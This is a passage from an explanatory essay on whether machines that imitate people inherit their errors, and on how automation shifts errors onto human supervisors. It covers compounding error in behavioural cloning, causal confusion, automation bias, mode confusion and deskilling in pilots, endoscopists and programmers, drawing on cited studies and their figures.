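A copy can also make errors that the person never made. Suppose a cloned driver steers slightly too far left. The car is now somewhere the recorded drivers seldom went, so the training data contain few examples of what to do next. The clone's next action is therefore less reliable and may take the car further out, where there are even fewer examples. This compounding error is why the clone's worst-case excess cost grows with the square of the task's length (the T²ε bound).

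Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the excess does grow that fast. They also tested a clone in a racing game, on a track that floats in space so that a kart can fall off the edge. The clone was a simple program that learned from a person's driving to steer using the images on the screen. Giving it more laps of human driving didn't reduce its falls. The laps were nearly all alike and taught it little about recovering from a mistake.

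Their remedy, DAgger, has the clone drive and then asks the expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. Those answers go into the training data, a new clone learns from everything collected so far, and the process repeats. On the floating track, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. Ross and colleagues proved a better bound for this kind of training:

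cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + uTε (plus a small constant)

Here ε is the clone's error rate in the situations it gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. In an invented example, a drive has 1,000 steps, each step costs at most 1, and the clone errs once in 1,000 steps. The old bound allows an excess of 1,000, which guarantees nothing because the whole drive can't cost more than that. If u is 5, the new bound allows an excess of about 5.

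Both bounds include the expert's own cost, which DAgger does not lower. An expert who speeds will also recommend speeding in the new situations.

More recent work has improved on the quadratic bound without further help from the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed clones trained with log loss, which penalises a clone by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The penalty is very large if the clone gave that action almost no chance. They proved that the excess cost of such clones grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, and does not grow if the total possible cost stays fixed as the task gets longer.

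This result holds only if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the clone can represent the expert's behaviour, and one rule in effect serves for every step. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the experts were trained programs, clones did no worse on longer tasks. People are less consistent, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can return when the expert is inconsistent, although it becomes linear again when mistakes are easy enough to recover from.

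Steering is harder to copy than a choice among a few buttons, because a clone can match a button exactly but can only come close to a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that error in continuous actions like steering can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system naturally damps disturbances and the expert's behaviour is simple. Their proof uses two systems, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to determine which one the clone is in. Imitating the expert closely enough to fit the data makes one of the two unstable.

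That is a worst case, and it applies to clones whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and involve at most simple randomness. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. It also helps to use action chunking, in which the clone predicts several actions at once and carries them out before observing the situation again.

Chunking makes a clone act on old information, and it reduces error partly because people act on old information too. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that, across 90 simulated robot tasks, the view from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current view did. Clones that chose one action at a time from a delayed view did as well as clones that used chunks. The pilots' reaction time in "Learning to Fly" had required a similar allowance.

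A clone's errors do not necessarily die out by themselves. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action in twelve simulated robot tasks and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. Most of the measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the clear ones, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and letting the clone choose a new action at every step rarely turned growth into shrinkage. A clone may not have learned to correct deviations that a human demonstrator would see and fix.

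### Cues that accompany the action

The reversed thrust rule in "Learning to Fly" was an early case of a second copying error, causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains it with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings well, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, when the light came on. But when the clone drives, nobody else presses the brake, so the light stays off and the clone doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the same program is trained without seeing the dashboard, it has to find a better cue, such as the pedestrian.

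More information can therefore make a copy worse while making it look better in the usual test. De Haan and colleagues give figures from an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. One copy was given the car's surroundings and its recent path, and the other was given only the surroundings.

| Clone | Prediction error on held-out human driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
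|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The clone that was also given the recent path predicted human actions more accurately but had nearly twice as many collisions. This is probably because the path showed what the driver had just been doing, and predicting that the driver will keep doing it is usually correct.

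As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any subset of the available cues, then finding out which subset works, either by letting the network act or by asking the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Like DAgger, this method needs information beyond the original recordings.

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call the problem a persistent hazard of imitation learning and note that each known form has needed its own fix. One form is inertia, in which a driving model that imitates people and takes its own speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

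Guo and colleagues found another form of this problem in robots that learn from human takeovers. They wanted a small add-on program to learn the correction, meaning the operator's action minus the robot's intended action. If the add-on can see the intended action, it can subtract that action and then has to learn the operator's whole action from scratch. Adding its output to the robot's intended action then cancels the robot's original skill. More data cannot help, because this is an exact solution to the training problem. When they hid the intended action from the add-on, two hours of human data raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0 to 53.3 percent.

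### False beliefs in text

Language models also begin with behavioural cloning with log loss, in which they are trained to give a high probability to the next word that a person wrote. Because words are discrete, the favourable results for log loss suit text better than steering. In simplified experiments with text generation, Foster and colleagues found that the quality of the copy depended little on length, although the pattern was less clear than in their control tasks.

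The guarantee covers only how closely the copy matches the "expert", which means whoever is being copied, good or bad. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same misconception, a very good copy will repeat it too, along with any biases in judgement that run through most of the text. Picking the most probable answer makes the problem worse, as it did for blunders that most chess players share.

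Later training can reduce these errors because it rewards answers for something other than resembling human text. How much it reduces them depends on how the answers are scored. A program that checks sums will penalise an arithmetic mistake no matter how many people make it. But human raters who believe a popular myth may prefer an answer that repeats it, and training on their ratings would then reinforce the error the model had copied.

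## The view that errors move to the people who supervise

Even if a machine copied none of the errors described above, the people who supervise it and take over from it could still make mistakes that weren't possible before. This concern comes from research on cockpits and industrial plants, but it applies equally to machines that imitate people.

### Fewer errors but worse ones

By 1980, microprocessors could automate much of what airline crews did by hand. Designers had a strong motive to use them, because investigators attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to human error. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) agreed that machines were extremely good at moment-to-moment control, but doubted that giving a function to a machine always makes the whole system safer. They thought cockpits might already have passed the best level of automation.

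Their reason was that automation gives crews different work, which can also go wrong. Crews have to set up the equipment, watch it and respond to its alarms. One crew entered a northern latitude instead of a southern one into the navigation system, discovered the mistake only after take-off and had to turn back. Another abandoned a take-off because of a false stall warning, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. On a small airliner leaving Los Angeles, a device designed to keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine disabled a healthy one, and the crew then shut down the other engine.

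These cases fall under different terms of the net-error formula, qm + (1 − q)n. The wrong latitude falls under (1 − q)n, because the equipment worked properly and the people using it spoiled the result. The false stall warning and the disabled engine fall under qm, because they were equipment errors that the crew failed to correct.

Wiener and Curry, who did not oppose automation, credited the ground proximity warning system, which Congress had made mandatory, with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain, despite its frequent false alarms. Unlike an autopilot, which the pilot must monitor, this system monitors the pilot, so it can catch human errors without taking over the flying. But warnings can also become too numerous to follow, and the Boeing 747 of the time had 455 warnings and caution alerts.

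Wiener went further in *Reflections on Human Error* (1989), suggesting that the crew's new role might lead to "fewer, but more critical errors". If so, a simple count of errors would overstate automation's benefit. For example, if automation halved the number of errors but the average remaining error did three times as much harm, total harm would rise by half.

### The work that designers leave behind

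Bainbridge developed the argument in more detail for operators of industrial plants. In her account, a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as many of their tasks as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not they add up to a sensible job. Mostly, the operators have to watch the automation for faults and take over when one occurs.

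People are poor at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm could do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem either, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. The automation may also hide a fault as it develops. If a cooler starts to fail, a controller that holds a tank at a steady temperature will compensate, and the temperature will look normal until the controller has no cooling left to add.

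Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. A plant installs the computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, so an operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. This objection is weaker when errors are easy to see, as when a car drifts out of its lane.

People who run a process by hand know its current state and where it is heading. Bainbridge noted that they sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they take charge, to gain this knowledge. An operator who takes over after a sudden alarm has to act without it. The process is also likely to be behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but that skill may have faded during long periods of watching.

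In the formula, both problems increase the miss rate, m. Supervision can also increase n. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions and now had to check the computer too.

Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. This implies that m rises as q falls, but we can't tell by how much from the argument alone. The effect also matters less for processes that can stop safely. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward solution where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight doesn't have that option.

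### Mode confusion

An autopilot has many modes, such as one that holds the current altitude and another that descends at a chosen rate. Mode confusion is a wrong belief about what the automation is doing or will do next. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on simulator studies, pilot surveys and incident reports to explain how it develops.

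A crew can expect one thing while the autopilot prepares to do another. This mismatch can begin when a pilot makes an entry that would be right in a different mode, or when the system changes modes by itself because of its sensor readings or internal logic. Crews generally discover it when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the system acts without an immediate instruction, pilots have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it will do next.

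Automation also tends to become harder to manage when something goes wrong. The crew needs more information and has to communicate more, so an awkward interface demands the most attention when the crew is busiest. A minor problem can then grow through a series of misunderstandings into what Woods and Sarter call a "going sour" accident.

Mode confusion counts mostly towards n, since the autopilot is doing what its settings require. In such cases, designers often replied that the system "performed as designed" and blamed erratic human behaviour. Woods and Sarter rejected that division and treated the problem as a breakdown in coordination between crew and machine. The total in the formula is the same whichever side gets the blame, but a test of the autopilot alone would record no error.

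Woods and Sarter do not give a rate for these errors. They found that coordination broke down occasionally in normal operations, but usually without significant consequences because crews had learned to work around the equipment's weaknesses. One piece of advice from training managers was, "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off."

### Missing the failures of a steady machine

These arguments all suggest that people will miss some failures of a machine that usually works. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested this with 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. Each participant kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a gauge's pointer moved away from its normal position. The system usually detected and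 corrected this. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

For one group, the system's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some members of this group and 9 of every 16 for the others. For the other group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the system was not completely reliable, but also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

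The groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 later ones. The group whose system varied in reliability was soon catching more than 80 percent of the system's failures, while the group whose system had constant reliability continued to catch few. In the last 20 minutes, the system stopped detecting anything, and the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up, although both groups had detected malfunctions well when they monitored the gauges by hand.

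The result supports the view that people check less when a machine behaves the same way for a long time, but it doesn't show that they check more reliable machines less. Within the constant group, people whose system caught 56 percent of malfunctions did no better than people whose system caught 88 percent, though the subgroups were small enough to hide a modest difference.

The constant group did no better with the joystick or the fuel, which suggests that it was not sensibly shifting its attention to those tasks because a machine was already watching the gauges. But Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the system's reliability. The misses therefore seem to come more from divided attention than from the boredom that Bainbridge described.

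Another experiment in the 1992 report tested planned handovers. Participants did a task by hand for ten minutes, let the automation do it for ten, and then took it back. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when participants returned to manual control. The experiment had only six people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect, but handing control back after a short break does not seem to cause much trouble by itself.

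### When the aid is silent or wrong

People can also follow an automatic system when it is wrong. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students follow a moving target with a joystick while responding to the same 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

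| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other figures from the total. On the silent events any response counted as correct, which helps explain why the unaided students did so much better on them than on the 88.)

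The students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3 percent of the same events. The aided group also followed the six wrong instructions 65 percent of the time, even though the correct information was on the screen, and nearly a quarter of the group followed all six.

We can put these results into the net-error formula. The aid was wrong or silent on 12 of the 100 events, so q is 0.12. The students failed to correct 6.4 of those 12 errors, which makes m about 0.53. They also got about 5 of the other 88 events wrong despite a correct prompt, so n is about 0.056:

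0.12 × 0.53 + 0.88 × 0.056 ≈ 0.113, compared with p ≈ 0.163

Errors did move, but the total still fell. The aid reduced errors on the 88 routine events from about 16 to 5, while its own failures led to about 6 errors of a kind that unaided students hardly ever made. The students' checking prevented almost no errors, since they made 11.3 and someone who followed every recommendation would have made 12.

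A less accurate aid could have increased the total number of errors. Each correct prompt raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, and each of the aid's errors lowered it by about 52 points. If those rates stayed the same, an aid that was wrong on more than about 20 percent of events would cause more errors than it prevented.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that adding a second person to watch the screen made no significant difference, and neither did telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions. Explaining both kinds of error beforehand reduced the wrong instructions that people followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce.

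Professional pilots also make errors when they supervise automation. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire to check. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, though they later said that the message alone would not have been enough evidence.

Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. At a higher degree, a system might recommend an action instead of only analysing information. As the degree increased, performance tended to improve while the automation worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.51. When the automation broke down and people had to take over, performance tended to get worse as the degree increased (−0.34).

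These correlations measure how consistently performance moved in one direction, but not how far, so they can't show whether the gains outweighed the losses. Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they believe complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree.

### Advice from AI

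Recent experiments with AI advice, some of it simulated, find the same kind of error, but its frequency varies widely. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. When the simulated AI gave wrong advice, people who received it misclassified 32 to 35 percent of the samples, while people working alone misclassified 4 percent of the same samples. Telling participants about the AI's errors made little difference at first. In a second phase, the error rates on these samples were 15 percent for informed participants, 24 percent for uninformed ones, and 6 percent for those who had worked alone.

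*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

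*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) found a smaller gap among clinicians, who were right 62.5 percent of the time with a correct AI suggestion and 40.0 percent with an incorrect one. Part of each gap comes from correct advice helping, so neither measures the harm from wrong advice alone.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared participants' readings of X-ray examinations before and after they saw an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). At these rates, even feedback that was wrong half the time would have raised average accuracy, though people would probably stop trusting an AI that was wrong so often. Making their own diagnosis first may have protected participants from some of the AI's mistakes.

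The pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites an older meta-analysis, which found that faulty computer advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Whether a study finds automation bias also depends on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while several of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's recommendations carefully. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making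 in medicine* (2026) also reports that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Laboratory results from novices may therefore overstate how often professionals would follow bad advice, although the mammography experiment shows that experienced professionals can still follow a good deal of it.

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. Participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at rates of 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. When supervisors overrule a system that is right and get the task wrong, the error counts toward n. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Measures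 that make supervisors more suspicious could reduce m but increase n.

### Rare failures

Failures were far more common in these experiments than they would be in an airliner. The automatic gauge monitor missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes, Skitka's aid failed on 12 percent of events, and 30 percent of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment were wrong. The detection rates may therefore not apply to equipment that rarely fails.

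Supervisors are probably worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. If a machine is very reliable, they have little reason to expect a failure, little practice in recognising one, and long periods in which nothing happens. The evidence is mostly indirect. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could be a problem even at reliabilities between 99 and 100 percent, but they tested nothing above 88 percent. Experiments with truly rare failures are difficult to run because, if a machine fails once in 10,000 events, a researcher would have to watch about 10,000 events to see one person respond to one failure.

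Even so, very rare failures add little to the total error rate, whether or not people catch them. In Skitka's experiment, the students caught some of the aid's errors, and those they missed contributed about 0.064 to that rate. If the aid had failed only once in 1,000 events and the students had missed every failure, the contribution would have been 0.001.

Whether automation reduces error depends on how rare its failures are compared with a person's own errors. Skitka's unaided students made errors on about 16 percent of events, so even a mediocre aid could help them. A skilled professional might make a harmful error once in 100,000 tasks. A machine that failed once in 1,000 would fail a hundred times as often, yet seldom enough for its supervisor to relax. Wiener and Curry called such intermediate reliability "quite insidious" because it gives people an impression of high reliability and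 may leave them unable to handle a failure. The supervisor would have to catch at least 99 percent of this machine's failures to do no worse than the professional working alone, even if supervision caused no new errors.

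## Whether supervisors keep the skill to take over

A supervisor who notices a failure in time still has to know what to do. Bainbridge predicted that this skill would fade in people who mostly watch, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, makes the same argument about AI. The three views start to disagree over whether the skill lasts. If supervisors keep it, a better machine leaves them fewer errors to fix, but if they lose it, they will handle the remaining handovers worse, which will reduce the machine's benefit.

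We need to distinguish hand skill, such as holding an aircraft at a set speed, from diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what should come next. We also need to consider knowledge that a supervisor never acquired because the system was always there. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, defines deskilling as the atrophy of a skill someone once had. It describes this harm as easy to see, because performance drops below an earlier standard, and in principle simple to treat, by bringing back the practice. People who never learned the skill have no earlier standard, so researchers have to compare them with people who learned without the system to detect the gap.

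### Pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well 16 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 could fly by hand and diagnose problems. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew a simulator with a copilot who followed instructions but offered no advice.

To test hand skill, the researchers had the pilots fly a programmed route first with the autopilot, then by hand with a display showing which control movements to make, and then by hand without that display. During the arrival, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot and in 5 of 48 in each hand-flown condition. The difference was not significant. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the hand-flown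 conditions, they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases. Still, their hand skill was mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes without either aid.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft along its route. None of them still practised beacon navigation. Nearly all of them could tune the equipment and fly to the beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot avoided all the navigation errors.

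Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that announces instrument faults and then introduced three faults:

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
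| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not identify the problem in time. When the first stall warning came during the airspeed failure, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5 percent when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their diagnostic skill if they actively follow what the automation does. However, a pilot who is generally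 less attentive might do worse on both measures without having lost any skill.

More fundamentally, the experiment shows that these pilots were weak at diagnosis but cannot show that they had got worse, because nobody had tested them before they spent years with automation and there was no comparison group without that experience. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that did measure a decline. Its pilots trained to proficiency, stopped flying for four months and then took another test. Their hand skill held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. However, they had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots can still learn something by watching.

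Hand skill may be less durable than these two experiments suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown approach and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) likewise found that practice and training made a difference among 57 Airbus pilots. With only 16 pilots, Casner and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate loss. Hand skill probably fades too, but more slowly than skill at diagnosis.

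### Endoscopists

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer equipment includes an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used it only on certain dates, so the endoscopists still did some examinations unaided. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection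 rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes them more likely. More than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for the examination. The endoscopists also became much busier after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busy endoscopists may look less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they looked.

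*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects these and other published criticisms. One is that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is only partly convincing, because the average did fall by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. But the average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed the same.

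The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3 percent, also lower than the 28.4 percent before the centres had AI. Perhaps the system made up for only part of a real loss of skill. But we would see the same pattern if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the endoscopists had less time.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill, since decades of experience would be unlikely to fade within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be complacency carried over to unaided work, and it might be quick to reverse.

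Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often an examination found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
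|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The experienced endoscopists also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

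Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. But a supervisor who takes over suddenly has been relying on the system until that moment, so the Polish conditions are closer to a handover.

In a third study, which ran for three years, endoscopists could also use AI in some examinations but not in others. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. Those who already had high detection rates continued to improve in their unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. Over three years, people can improve for other reasons, which could hide a small loss of skill. The evidence that AI makes experienced endoscopists worse is weak, since it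 comes mainly from one study with a serious workload problem.

### People who never learn the skill

The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial which warned that AI could be a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until the AI is taken away. The inexperienced endoscopists in the Norwegian study did slightly better in the last phase than in the first, but they had also gained well over a year of experience. Without a group that trained entirely without AI, we can't tell whether they learned less than they otherwise would have.

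Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, while the other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

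The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), the skill people need most when they check a program that an AI has written. The group without AI probably did better because it had more practice. Its median member ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

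Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent, and the four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24 percent. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been better learners anyway. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, so it is weak evidence about skills that take years to develop.

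AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students randomly assigned access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The few who had AI write for them submitted better essays at first, but not a week later, when they had to write without it.

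The instructions and pay may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them according to their performance. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee. Most workplaces are probably closer to the second experiment, so Shen and Tamkin's less encouraging result may be the better guide to how future supervisors will learn on the job.

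Good work done with AI can hide a lack of understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an AI agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users produced more accurate games but understood their own code much less. Among them, novices and experts produced equally accurate code, but the novices understood less of it. An employer who saw only the finished games could not have told which of these students could fix one.

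### Which skills supervisors still need

Some skills may not be worth keeping. In Rosenkrans's *Top-Level Automation* (2012), a report on a pilots' safety forum, Boeing's Mike Carriker says that if both engines of a 787 fail, the autopilot stays engaged while the engines try to restart. Airbus test pilot Terry Lutz adds that pilots now need new, largely mental skills. If automation can handle failures that once required hand flying, losing the skill to fly by hand matters less. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because programmers can easily correct syntax errors with a web search or an AI query.

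This argument is much weaker for diagnosis. Lutz also explained that a fully automatic recovery system would be very hard to test in all the unusual situations where pilots might need it. People will therefore face some of the strangest failures themselves, and those require the most diagnosis.

Faded skills may return with a little practice, but the evidence for this is thin. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots who at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the three faults no better than the others. The researchers suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. Manual practice may still help if it includes unfamiliar failures. People who never learned the skill need full training, because a short refresher can only restore a skill they once had.

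### From weaker skill to harm

None of these studies observed a sudden handover in real work. Casner and colleagues counted errors in a simulator, and Shen and Tamkin used a quiz. The endoscopy studies involved real patients, but the endoscopists knew in advance that they would work without AI. Also, many missed adenomas never become cancer. At the pilots' forum, Helena Reidemar of the pilots' union mentioned the crew of Air France Flight 447, but one accident cannot show how the same crew would have done with more practice.

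The limited evidence on patients' outcomes does not suggest that deskilling has cancelled out the benefits of AI. In an observational study reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11 percent of patients developed colorectal cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21 percent before it. Other improvements in care could explain some of this difference. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths.

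Total harm from handovers also depends on how often they happen. In an invented example, a system hands over control once in 1,000 trips and the person mishandles one handover in 50, which makes one failure in 50,000 trips. Engineers then improve the system so that it hands over once in 10,000 trips, but the person gets out of practice and mishandles one in 10. Each handover is now five times as likely to go wrong, but the failure rate has halved to one in 100,000 trips. The person would have to mishandle more than one handover in five before the total rose above its original level.

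Fading skill would be a bigger problem if it continued after the system had stopped improving. This could happen as people who have always had the system replace retiring colleagues who learned the job without it. The system would still hand control to people as often as before, so any further loss of skill would increase the total number of errors.

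## Whether cockpit automation reduced airline accidents

The airline accident record can help show whether automation reduces the total number of harmful errors or moves them to the people who supervise it, because airlines have used cockpit automation for decades and official bodies investigate serious accidents in detail. Airliner autopilots are engineered and do not imitate pilots, so the record can't show whether a system that copies people inherits their errors.

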